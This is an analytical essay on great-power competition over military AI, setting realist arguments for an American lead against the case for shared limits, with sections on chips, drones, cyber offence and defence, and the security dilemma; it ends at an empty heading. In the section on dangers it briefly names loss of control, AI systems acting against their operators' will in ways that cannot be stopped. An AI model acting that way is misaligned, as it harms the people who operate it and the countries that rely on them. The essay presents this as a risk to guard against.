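# Great-power competition over military AI, and the case for shared security through global governance

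## The rivalry over military AI and the question it raises

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for tasks such as sorting satellite pictures, recommending targets, steering drones or drafting paperwork. The United States and China lead in it. Both are great powers, meaning states able to contend militarily with any other. Russia is only partly a great power because its economy is much smaller, but it has a vast nuclear arsenal and several years of experience in drone warfare. All three governments are building AI into their forces, and each says it is doing so for safety. Scholars of international relations disagree about whether this will make them safer. Some hold that a state risks coercion or attack if it lets a rival pull ahead, while others hold that the race itself produces much of the danger and that states would be safer under shared rules.

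### What armed forces do with AI

Much military AI is used far from any battlefield. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is giving commercial models such as Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok to a workforce of more than three million, according to the department's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*. The dispute is over uses closer to combat.

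A decision-support system is software that analyses battlefield data and recommends targets or actions to a human commander. One example is Agent Network, one of seven lead projects in the American strategy. It is meant to produce AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, for planning campaigns and for the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Human control is the requirement that people make, and can answer for, decisions to use force. A large part of the dispute over it is about how much a person who still gives the order really decides once software has chosen which targets to show.

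An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Israeli Harpy has worked this way for decades. A crew launches it towards an area, where it circles in search of radar signals and dives onto a radar that matches its programming. Defence ministries use the word "autonomous" more loosely. In 2026 the Pentagon sent its command for the Middle East more than 1,300 one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves on impact, and counts them among its autonomous capabilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026). A drone that flies itself to coordinates chosen by a person is not an autonomous weapon in the strict sense.

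In cyber operations, AI can search for flaws that let intruders into computer systems. In August 2025, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended a two-year contest in which competing programs searched large bodies of code for flaws the organisers had planted, and wrote repairs for most of those they found. The contest was about defence, but programs that can find flaws to repair can also find them for attackers.

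Nuclear command consists of the sensors, communications and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and order a response. In October 2024, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, said his command was developing AI tools to help leaders respond to complex events under time pressure. He also said that AI must never make the decisions for them. A month later Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

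### The American build-up

Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, set the present course in a memorandum of 9 January 2026, the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), which aims for "Military AI Dominance". Hegseth writes that the United States already leads and must build on that lead. He calls the military transformation a race, expects it to remain one "for the foreseeable future", and concludes that speed wins.

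The orders require the armed forces to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement not set by statute, and Hegseth's list of "blockers" to eliminate includes testing and certification policies that slow experiments and fielding. AI suppliers must accept contracts that permit "any lawful use", because the department wants models free of company policies that might limit lawful military applications. Each of the seven lead projects has a single named leader and had six months to produce a first demonstration.

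In the memorandum, Hegseth tells his commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not estimate either risk or define alignment. In AI research, the word means how closely a system's behaviour matches what its makers and users intend. That is the natural reading here, though he could also have meant agreement among the department's many offices. He gave his reason for moving fast in a speech launching the strategy, saying that America's adversaries were already running "a wartime arms race", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *US to become AI-first warfighting force to ensure military lead*.

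On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, the highest peacetime rank. According to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026), he said that the pace of war was changing faster than the Pentagon's system for buying weapons, and pointed to Ukraine, where both armies continually alter their drones. The command would combine a few sophisticated weapons with masses of cheap ones. It would also have "service-like authorities", meaning control over people, money and purchasing as well as operations. For the next year, an interim effort called Project Agincourt pairs frontline operators with engineers and companies, and tests systems in exercises and, where possible, in combat.

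The target date for the Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command is 1 October 2027, but Congress must approve it first, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress*. Senators had proposed something similar in their version of the annual defence policy bill. Support looks weaker in the House, judging by Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. That article also covers a Pentagon memo of 3 December with plans to name a commander for nomination by early January.

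For fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon requested $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and moving supplies under attack, and another $21 billion for munitions, counter-drone technology and advanced systems such as uncrewed jets that fly beside piloted ones. A year earlier it had requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for counter-drone work, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). The categories do not match exactly, but the increase is large however they are compared. The budget of one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, would rise from $225.9 million to as much as $54.6 billion. The group took over from Replicator, a Biden-era programme to buy thousands of drones cheap enough to lose.

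Congress has not agreed to the $53.6 billion, so the request is better evidence of what the Pentagon wants than of what it will get. The administration put the money into a package that it hoped to pass by reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve spending by simple majority. The Senate Appropriations Committee's regular defence bill has $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. By early December the White House budget director, Russell Vought, had acknowledged that reconciliation was probably a dead end, though he still expected to reach the full defence total by "different vehicles", according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*.

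Rivals can respond before the vote. Within hours of Hegseth's speech, China's state news agency reported the new command and a $74 billion request for drone and counter-drone technology (Xinhua, *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"*, 2026).

### China and Russia

In its doctrine, China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) anticipates "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI is used throughout sensing, planning and fighting. Chinese military writers place this stage after mechanisation (engines and armour) and informatisation (networks and precision weapons). The Pentagon's latest annual report on China's military, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), states that Beijing believes the next revolution in warfare will come when armed forces fully integrate AI, big data and advanced computing, in a passage quoted in California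 Insider's *5 Key Findings from the Pentagon Report on China’s Military*. The report also describes a PLA that measures itself against the United States as the "strong enemy" and expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025) relates that the Pentagon's analysts see China catching up in generative AI, which produces text and images.

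A defence ministry asking for money has reason to describe its rival as strong, so these judgements deserve some caution. Beijing's own account supports the central point, though. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, available on the website of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the government declares that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race with other countries". It adds in the same sentence that China "advances its military intelligence", which here evidently means building AI into its forces, not espionage. It gives four criteria for how far to go: national security requirements, the practical needs of defence, the state of the PLA's own development, and "global military revolution trends". Although an American planner could read the sentence as a denial, a Chinese planner could read it as an order to keep up, because the last criterion ties Chinese plans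 to what other armed forces are doing.

The rest of the Chinese position is about restraint. The white paper calls for human control over all relevant weapons to prevent unauthorised actions, and for an international framework that includes every country. In a separate statement, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asks states, "especially those major countries", not to seek absolute military advantage through AI, and warns of misunderstandings and miscalculations. According to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, Chinese arms control official Li Chijiang repeated the appeal at an international meeting on military AI, where both China and the United States declined to join the resulting declaration. Since the United States has the declared lead, a rule against absolute advantage would constrain it first. China's appeal may be sincere, but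 one would expect the country in second place to take this position whatever its motives.

Russia has less computing power and fewer leading AI companies than the United States or China. President Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and Russian diplomats have since argued that people should keep control of autonomous weapons but that each state should decide for itself how. The war in Ukraine has shaped Russia's military use of AI more than doctrine has. Drones, most of them steered by people, cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties, according to an estimate in *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Russian forces have used the same methods against Ukraine. In September 2026 the American defence news site Defense One ran a report whose headline accused Russia of using American-built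 AI to make drones, "cyberattack bots" and false news. Russia also relies on China, whose state-owned firms supply its arms industry with semiconductors and sensors, according to the Pentagon's report.

### The vocabulary of the dispute

International relations scholars use "anarchy" to mean the absence of any authority above states that could protect them. It does not mean chaos. A state under attack has no equivalent of the police to call. It can appeal to the United Nations Security Council, but the United States, China and Russia each hold a veto there. Realism is the view that under anarchy states must rely on their own power for safety. When Hegseth calls for "hard-nosed realism" in his memorandum, he uses the word in its everyday sense, to oppose what he regards as idealistic limits on military AI.

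Deterrence means persuading a rival not to attack by making it clear that the attack would fail or that the rival would lose more than it gained. The Pentagon's report on China describes the aim as "being so strong that aggression is not even considered". An arms race is a contest in which states build up their forces in response to what their rivals have or may soon have. By that definition, a government can sincerely deny being in an arms race and still be in one if it is building up in response to a rival. A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond.

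### Safe from what?

All these terms depend on an idea of safety, but governments seldom specify which danger they mean. Military AI poses three dangers.

The most familiar fear is domination by a rival. A state may fear conquest, or it may fear that another will grow strong enough to dictate terms without fighting. The extreme case is a decisive advantage, a lead so large that rivals could no longer resist the state that holds it. American officials explain their policy mainly in these terms. In the preface to the China report, they write that the United States does not seek to "strangle, dominate, or humiliate" China, and wants only to keep any country in the region from being able to dominate America or its allies. A reader in Beijing may find this hard to reconcile with a strategy whose title promises American "dominance" in military AI. Chinese leaders have a similar fear. According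 to the same report, they believe that both parties in Washington are committed to containing China's rise.

A state that is in no danger of conquest can still end up in a war nobody wanted. One government may mistake another's exercise for an attack, or a collision at sea may lead each side to respond to the other's last step. The Pentagon's analysts expect American and Chinese forces to operate ever closer to each other as the PLA extends its reach. They also record that in late 2024 the PLA turned down a meeting with the US defence secretary and a call from the most senior US officer. More weapons would not obviously reduce this danger, but telephone lines between the two militaries might, and the Pentagon says it is opening more of them.

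An AI system may also fail in conditions that its makers did not test, or an enemy may corrupt it. The gravest case is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' will in ways that cannot be stopped or undone. Such a failure may well harm the state that owns the system first, and a lead over rivals does not protect against it.

A policy that reduces one of these dangers can increase another. Deploying the newest model within 30 days may keep a rival from pulling ahead, but it leaves less time to discover how the model fails. Faster warning software may protect a government from a surprise attack, but it may also raise a false alarm. In his sentence about speed and alignment, Hegseth ranks the danger from a rival above the danger from the technology and does not mention accidental war. The Chinese papers name miscalculation and unauthorised action as dangers but still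 commit the PLA to preparing for worst-case scenarios.

### Two positions

The realist case for competing begins with anarchy: no authority above states can guarantee that a rival with better military AI will refrain from using it. A promise not to build such systems is also hard to check, because they are largely software. A government that wants to protect its people must therefore build them too, and quickly enough that no rival can expect to gain by attacking. On this view, a lead keeps the peace because the weaker side sees that aggression would fail and does not attack. If one side holds back, the other gains the advantage. Those who argue this way usually accept that AI will cause accidents, but reply that a careful state in the lead has more time to make its systems safe, and more influence over everyone else's, than one chasing a careless rival. Realists disagree about how much power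 is enough, but agree that each state must secure it for itself.

The opposing case is that the competition defeats its own purpose. The United States builds military AI because China might, China builds it in response, and both end up with more weapons and a more frightened adversary. Haste leaves less time to test systems and for leaders to think, which raises the risk of malfunctions and accidental war for every country, including the one that is ahead. Denise Garcia, a political scientist, argues in *The AI Military Race* for what she calls common good governance, in which governments and other bodies work together to create global public goods that benefit all peoples. A global public good is a benefit, such as a closed ozone hole, that reaches every country and is not used up by any of them. Agreed limits on military AI would be another. The argument does not depend on states trusting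 each other. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties while each was aiming thousands of nuclear warheads at the other, because both judged that the treaties made them safer.

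## How a lead in military AI is meant to protect a state

The realist belief that a lead in military AI protects a country applies an older belief about power to a new technology. In *Can China Rise Peacefully?*, the political scientist John Mearsheimer presents the boldest form of that older belief. He calls it offensive realism because he expects great powers to look for chances to gain power at each other's expense. He does not think they enjoy doing this, and he calls the result a tragedy.

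### Why the strongest state should be the safest

Mearsheimer makes five assumptions. States are the main actors in world politics and operate in anarchy. Every state has some capacity to attack others. No state can be certain of another's intentions, especially its future ones, since nobody knows who will govern a country in five years. Every state puts survival ahead of its other goals, because a state that does not survive cannot pursue them. States are rational, by which he means they are reasonably good at finding strategies for survival.

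Each assumption is mild, and none requires any state to be aggressive. Together they give every government a reason to be afraid, because its neighbour can hurt it and may one day want to. Under anarchy, the surest protection is to be so much stronger than the neighbour that an attack would be foolish. Mearsheimer gives the example of the United States, which no country in the Western Hemisphere would dare to attack. A great power that reasons this way tries to gain power and to stop its rivals from gaining it. Its ultimate aim is hegemony, which means being the only great power. Since armies are hard to move and supply across oceans, Mearsheimer thinks the most a state can achieve is hegemony in its own region.

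The argument depends most on the assumption about intentions. In an interview, *Conversations in International Relations* (2006), Mearsheimer accepts that states that wanted only to survive, and had no reason to suspect each other of wanting more, would have nothing to fear. He says that showing states can communicate their intentions to each other would deal his theory "a mortal blow". His interviewer proposed the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev as an example, since he reassured the West by cutting the forces best suited to a surprise attack. Mearsheimer answered that the Soviet collapse had done far more than any signal. Intentions can also change quickly. Mearsheimer (2025) notes that the United States and China were allies against Japan in 1945 and enemies within five years.

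Mearsheimer argues that people worry constantly about even a small chance of violent death because the consequences are so terrible, and a government can reason about an unlikely war in the same way. This is the realists' best argument for building military AI. If a government builds it and never needs it, it has wasted some money, but if it needs military AI and has not built it, it may lose a war or its independence and cannot go back and choose again. The argument does not depend on believing that China's leaders are planning an attack. Its weak point is the assumption that building military AI needlessly would only waste money.

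Beijing can draw the same conclusion from the theory as Washington. In *The Rise of China Will Not Be Peaceful at All*, Mearsheimer (2005) argued that the Chinese were neither more principled than the Americans nor less concerned about survival. He expected China to try to dominate Asia as the United States dominates the Americas, and the United States to go to great lengths to stop it. By this reasoning, a Chinese lead in AI would protect China for the same reasons that an American lead would protect the United States, but only one of them can lead at a time.

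### Enough power, or the most

Kenneth Waltz, the realist whose work Mearsheimer builds on and disputes, wrote in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* that in crucial situations states' ultimate concern is security, not power. Scholars call this view defensive realism. It holds that a state that builds up more power than it needs alarms others, who arm themselves and form alliances against it, so a sensible state stops when it has enough. *The Best Defense*, a National Interest review of Mearsheimer's main book, contrasts this with his view that even powerful states seldom believe they have enough power while others still have a lot.

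Mearsheimer's own history gives Waltz some support. By Mearsheimer's count, six great powers have seriously tried to dominate their regions in modern times: the United States, Napoleonic France, imperial Germany, Nazi Germany, imperial Japan and the Soviet Union. Only the United States succeeded, and its neighbours were weak, while the strong states of Europe were an ocean away. The other five faced opposing coalitions or exhausted themselves, which is a poor record for a strategy meant to ensure survival. Mearsheimer could reply that these states had to try because stopping short would also have been dangerous, but it is hard to see what evidence would settle that.

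In AI policy, an offensive realist wants the widest possible lead and wants to slow the rival down, while a defensive realist wants AI good enough that an attack on the country or its allies would fail, and could tolerate a rival with equally good AI. The Pentagon's declared goal of "Military AI Dominance" is closer to the first view. Neither school expects AI to end the need for self-protection. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, Waltz called nuclear weapons perhaps the greatest change in the means of war in history, and held that they changed how states protect themselves without changing anarchy.

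### From better software to a safer country

Realists of both kinds need to explain how better software prevents an attack. The most direct way is through targeting. To hit something that moves, an army must find it, identify it and get a weapon to it before it leaves. The technology investor and film-maker Charles Ferguson (2026) writes in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* that software in Ukraine helps to find and identify targets almost in real time, using satellite pictures, drone video, hacked security cameras and mobile phones. He describes the front as a strip some 20 miles wide where soldiers often survive for only minutes. Such software helps a defender because an attacker has to gather troops or ships before moving, and large groups, such as an invasion fleet crossing the Taiwan Strait, are easy to find.

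But the attacker can use the same tools to find the defender's radars and airfields. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army wants AI to decide and act faster than its adversaries. Faster targeting makes a defending country safer only if that country gains more from it than the attacker does, or is well ahead.

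AI is also meant to protect a state by letting it field large numbers of cheap drones. Weapons without crews can be smaller, cheaper and disposable, so an army can afford many of them. AI raises the number further because a drone that steers itself needs neither a pilot nor a radio link, which an enemy can jam. According to Ferguson, Ukraine makes 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day and carried out more than 800,000 successful drone strikes in 2025. He also describes "drone walls", in which thousands of drones watch a stretch of front and attack whatever enters it. Many of his figures come from Ukrainian officials, who have reason to advertise success, but the Reuters estimate that drones cause most Russian casualties supports the broad picture. Large numbers of drones have let Ukraine, a country of 40 million, hold off one with more than three times as many people. It is less clear that numbers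 help the United States stay ahead of China, because Ferguson expects Chinese manufacturers to make between 8 and 15 million drones in 2026, while a Pentagon plan of December 2025 aimed for 300,000 military drones by 2027.

A lead in AI models matters more directly in cyber defence. Whoever has the best model can look for flaws in their own software before an enemy with a weaker model finds them. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that the American laboratories' lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, according to The Straits Times (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The lead helps only where someone installs the fixes, and a water company running twenty-year-old software may take a long time to do so.

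A lead in military AI is meant to protect a state partly by deterring attack. Strategists distinguish deterrence by punishment, in which the attacker expects severe retaliation, from deterrence by denial, in which the attacker expects to fail. A lead in targeting, drones and cyber defence works by denial. If Chinese planners conclude that they would lose their fleet in an invasion of Taiwan, they will advise against it, and the lead will have protected everyone without being used.

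A lead can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it. Mearsheimer treats a rival's capabilities as fairly easy to measure because they are mostly objects that can be seen and counted. That assumption fits AI badly. Satellites can count tanks, ships and data centres, but they cannot show how well a targeting program works. A government cannot deter anyone with software it keeps secret, but demonstrating the software helps the rival to copy it or find a counter. A country could therefore be well ahead and still be attacked by a rival that underestimated it.

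### Inventing and adopting

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked in the Pentagon, doubts that the country with the best technology will necessarily have the strongest forces. For example, the British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but because it was the best in the world at fighting with battleships, it at first saw carriers as a source of spotter planes for them. The American and Japanese navies used carriers as floating airfields, which changed naval war.

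According to Horowitz's adoption capacity theory, money and organisation determine how fast a military innovation spreads and whom it helps. The money needed depends on the price of each unit and whether the technology comes from the commercial market or only from military research. An innovation is hard to adopt organisationally if it changes what a force thinks its main task is, or threatens the standing of the people who run it, such as fighter pilots in an air force. Rich armed forces can meet the financial requirement more easily than poor ones, but they may be worse at organisational change, because officers find it hard to argue for upheaval in a force that believes it is already the best.

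AI complicates the prediction because, as Horowitz argues, it is more like electricity or the combustion engine than a missile. If its military uses stay close to its commercial ones, they will spread quickly and early leaders will not stay ahead for long. If they depend on secret military research, or on computing power that only the richest can afford, early leaders will keep more of their advantage. Writing in 2018, he could not tell which would happen.

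As of 2026, the Pentagon relies on commercial models for general-purpose software, and other governments can often buy or imitate these. But battlefield data are much harder to get. Ukraine has the best, while China, which has not fought a war since 1979, lacks them. Ferguson counts battlefield data among four things that will decide military power, along with drone factories, AI infrastructure and the political ability to use all of these despite resistance from established interests. He thinks the last may be the most important.

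Ferguson's main example of failed adoption is the American war with Iran in 2026. He judges that the United States, with the world's leading AI industry, lost a war it should have won because its armed forces had spent their money on expensive crewed ships and aircraft and had no large drone force. His account of how a modernised force would have fared is speculation, and the war's outcome had political causes too. Even so, the country with the strongest AI companies went to war without the drones that a much poorer country was producing by the million, the sort of gap Horowitz's theory predicts. The command for autonomous warfare that Hegseth announced in September is an attempt to close that gap.

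### The case for staying ahead, in policy

American officials and advisers have made a version of the realist argument for years. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created and former Google chief Eric Schmidt chaired, warned in its 2021 final report that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era. It wanted the armed forces ready for AI by 2025 and American chipmaking at least two generations ahead of China's.

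Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that he expected AI to take over the work of AI researchers within a few years and then improve very quickly, so that even a lead of months could give a state an overwhelming military advantage. He called for a government-led project, much tighter security against Chinese theft, and a lead long enough to leave time for safety work at the most dangerous stage.

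RAND, a policy research organisation, made a more cautious version of the case in a 2026 paper, summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*. RAND starts from the premise that nobody knows which strategy is best, and concludes that the United States should spend now to keep its options open, so that it can still secure an advantage later. The money would go to modernising the security services, but also to AI safety research and tools for verifying agreements, which a government set only on winning would have little reason to fund.

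In the autumn of 2026, Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House task force on "super intelligence" (the administration's name for AI), listed China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as competitors and said "We need to stay ahead of them", according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race*. President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) includes the remark in its account of a speech in which Bessent promised both competition and joint work on shared risks.

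These officials have a historical reason to worry. In 1790 Europe and India each had about a quarter of the world's manufacturing output and China about a third. By 1900 Europe had 62 per cent, China 6 per cent and India less than 2. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 per cent of the world's land. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives these figures to show how an industrial lead can become a military one (CNAS 2021). India and China lost some or all of their independence, and not because they had threatened anyone. But the lead that caused this was large and took a century to build.

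### How far ahead is the United States?

The American lead is largest in chips. Huawei is China's main maker of AI chips, and the American company Nvidia dominates the world market. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and expects the gap to shrink to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese production grows. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9 over the same two years. Multiplied together, these figures put Nvidia's total output of computing power at roughly 200 times Huawei's in 2026, and it would still be about 100 times as large in 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* similarly concludes that even a hundredfold rise in Huawei's production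 by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's.

Comparing data centres shows the gap in years. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is about 7 per cent of the total at the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. According to Epoch AI, the largest site in August 2024 had the equivalent of about 80,000 H100s, and the record has doubled every seven months since then. Horinger is therefore a little over two years behind. Epoch AI projects that it will reach 141,000 in early 2028. The world's largest site had passed that size by February 2025, so the lag in early 2028 would be about three years.

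The lag is much shorter in models. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and in late 2026 these were only months behind the strongest American models. This is partly because Chinese developers have not depended on Chinese chips. They prefer Western chips when they can get them, partly because the software for domestic ones is unstable and badly documented, as Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains. They have also been able to rent computing power in data centres abroad, a practice the US Commerce Department moved to restrict further on 16 November.

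How long the lead in computing lasts therefore depends a good deal on Washington's own decisions. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million H200s, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, to China in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could make itself until 2028 or 2029. China has ordered few so far. Bessent attributed this to its wish to build up its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind".

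Theft could shorten the lead much faster, since a trained model is a file that can be copied. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee and accused him of hiding a recording device in a conference room where staff discussed research and product plans. Clayton cited the case as evidence of how far people will go to overtake the United States, but did not say that a government was behind it. Such cases show that somebody is trying to steal from AI companies, but outsiders cannot know how much has already been taken. Theft is unnecessary with open-weight models, so a smaller power that could never train a leading model can run one that is only months old.

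### What a lead of months buys

An army can lose a lead of months by adopting new models slowly. If American models were eight months ahead, but the American armed forces took two years to put a new model into use and the Chinese took one, Chinese soldiers would have software four months ahead of the Americans'. Hegseth's 30-day rule is meant to prevent this, but installing a model takes far less time than changing how a brigade fights, which is the subject of Horowitz's theory.

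A lead of a few months matters more in cyber operations, where a better model can be useful on the day it is ready. It would also matter more if Aschenbrenner is right that AI will soon speed up its own development, because the leader would keep pulling away while the follower was catching up. In most other areas, munitions stocks, training or distance to the battlefield would easily outweigh such a lead, which is far shorter than the decades-long industrial lead that let Europeans conquer much of the world.

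A lead can also give a government time for caution, as Aschenbrenner hoped, but the government can use that time only by giving up the lead. If it is six months ahead and spends six months on extra testing, its rival catches up. A government that believes its safety depends on being ahead will be unwilling to do this, so the argument that a lead makes AI safer holds only for a government that is willing to give up its lead.

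### The absence of great-power war since 1945

The best evidence that rivalry keeps the peace is that the great powers have competed hard since 1945 without fighting a major war against each other. Ferguson credits the American-led order of alliances, nuclear weapons and treaties with preventing direct war between nuclear powers. This slightly overstates the record, since Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in 1999, when all four countries had nuclear weapons. American and Chinese soldiers also fought in Korea from 1950 to 1953, although China did not yet have nuclear weapons and many scholars do not count it as a great power at the time. Still, there has been no war on the scale of the two world wars.

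It is hard to say how much of this is due to any state's superiority. *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (Mearsheimer, 2026) covers 226 years of great-power competition. According to a summary in India's World, it divides them into periods with several great powers until 1945, two until 1991, one until 2016 and several again since then. The powers also competed for security before 1945, which made that age particularly war-prone, so competition alone cannot explain why the wars stopped. Both the number of great powers and the weapons had changed.

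When the United States was the only great power, no other state dared to attack it, and it used its freedom to fight a series of wars against weaker countries. Great powers did not fight each other in those years, but Mearsheimer points out that they cannot when there is only one. The period is therefore weaker evidence for superiority than it first seems.

In the remaining case, the Cold War, only the United States had nuclear weapons until 1949, and it stayed far ahead for well over a decade after that. By the 1970s the Soviet Union had caught up. Peace held throughout, and the most dangerous crisis, over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, came while the United States was still ahead. If superiority had kept the peace, one would expect the worst crisis to have come after the Soviet Union caught up. A simpler explanation is that by the 1960s each side could destroy the other whatever happened,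 so neither could gain from a war. Mearsheimer himself explains Soviet restraint this way in *Conversations in International Relations*, where he says that the Soviet Union never tried nuclear blackmail against the United States because Washington could respond in kind.

A realist can answer that mutual vulnerability took continued effort to maintain. Each side had to keep building submarines, missiles and warning systems so that the other could not strike without suffering retaliation, and if one had stopped, the balance might have failed. This is a good argument for keeping up with a rival. It supports Waltz's goal better than Mearsheimer's, and it gives no reason to think that being well ahead in AI would have the same effect.

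## How arming against a rival can leave both less safe

Those who argue for a lead in military AI say little about how the rival will respond. John Herz, the political scientist who named the security dilemma in 1950, described it as a vicious circle. The circle can start even when everyone wants only safety. People who fear attack build up their strength, and their neighbours then feel less safe and prepare for the worst, which seems to confirm the original fear.

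States can rarely defend themselves without also becoming able to threaten others. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the example of the British navy. Britain needed a fleet strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any such fleet could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies, whatever the British intended. British ministers often overlooked this, though they readily saw the threat in the fleet Germany began to build before the First World War.

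Jervis argues that we survive anarchy because the security dilemma is much worse at some times than at others. It is mild when a state can misjudge its rival and remain safe. Some Americans opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb because they thought the country would still be safe if the Soviet Union built one first. The programme's supporters expected a catastrophe in that case, so they thought the country could not wait. Aschenbrenner and others who believe that a lead of months in AI could be overwhelming are in the same position as those supporters.

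Jervis considers two other conditions crucial: whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether defensive arms look different from offensive ones.

### Whether AI favours attack or defence

For Jervis, attack has the advantage when destroying the other side's army and taking its land is easier than defending one's own. A simple test is how much a state must spend on defence to cancel each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. If 50 cents is enough, the state can restore its safety with a smaller build-up than the one that alarmed it. The rival then needs an even smaller one, and the build-ups shrink until they stop. If it takes two dollars, each build-up is larger than the last.

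Mistaken beliefs about the balance between attack and defense can do as much harm as the balance itself. Bismarck's quick victories had persuaded European governments that attack would win, so before 1914 they armed heavily and planned to move first. But in the war that followed, trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis writes that if the governments had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory, without frightening one another.

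Nobody can yet say whether AI favours attack or defence, partly because it is not a single weapon. *Swords and Shields*, an analysis of autonomy in warfare, notes that autonomy can go into almost any weapon, so the overall effect depends on which uses turn out to matter most. The answer may also depend on how much of a weapon both sides have. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out that a wall along a whole border costs twice as much as a wall along half of it but is worth far more than twice as much, because an attacker can walk round the end of the half-wall. In their models of ground invasion and cyberattack, raising both sides' investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

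Cyberattack is the clearest example of this pattern. Suppose a computer system has ten hidden flaws, and attacker and defender each have the same chance of finding any one of them. The attacker can exploit only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses. If the chance is 10 per cent, the attacker can expect 0.9 such flaws. At 50 per cent it can expect 2.5, and at 90 per cent 0.9 again. Better AI tools for both sides could therefore make attack easier for years before they make it harder. Attack will become harder only if defenders also repair the flaws they find faster than programmers add new ones.

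Missiles have no such turning point. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a standard formula for the expected number of hits on a ship, Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A), where A is the number of attacking missiles, D the number of interceptors, P the chance that an interceptor destroys its target, and Q the chance that a surviving missile hits. If P is one half, Q is 1 and the ship fires one interceptor at each missile, then 10 missiles produce an expected 5 hits and 100 produce 50, so hits increase tenfold even though the number of interceptors rises as fast as the number of missiles. The ship cannot block every missile by adding interceptors, because they would get in each other's way.

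Drones might defend better because they can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, so a large enough swarm could keep attackers out of the air around a target. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought this plausible but far from certain, and in 2019 they still called attacks by armed swarms speculative. Ukraine's drone walls now do something similar along the front, which lends their idea some support. In *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, Cogan and Panda argue that drones can strengthen Taiwan's defence by raising an invader's losses and complicating its supply, provided that procurement is cheap, factories can keep producing, and doctrine changes.

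The evidence is no more settled outside the battlefield. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats the effect of AI on attack and defence as an open question. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that the question may not be worth much effort, since the goal is to help defenders either way. That is sensible advice for an engineer, but the answer matters to a defence planner deciding how alarmed to be by a rival's programme.

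*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* challenges the idea that a greater advantage for the attacker always makes things worse. In its model, two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They fare best when defence is strong and worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because peace then requires heavy arms spending and the wars that do happen are large. When attack has a very strong advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and do less damage. Where nuclear weapons are involved, however, even a short war could be devastating for both sides.

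### Telling defensive arms from offensive ones

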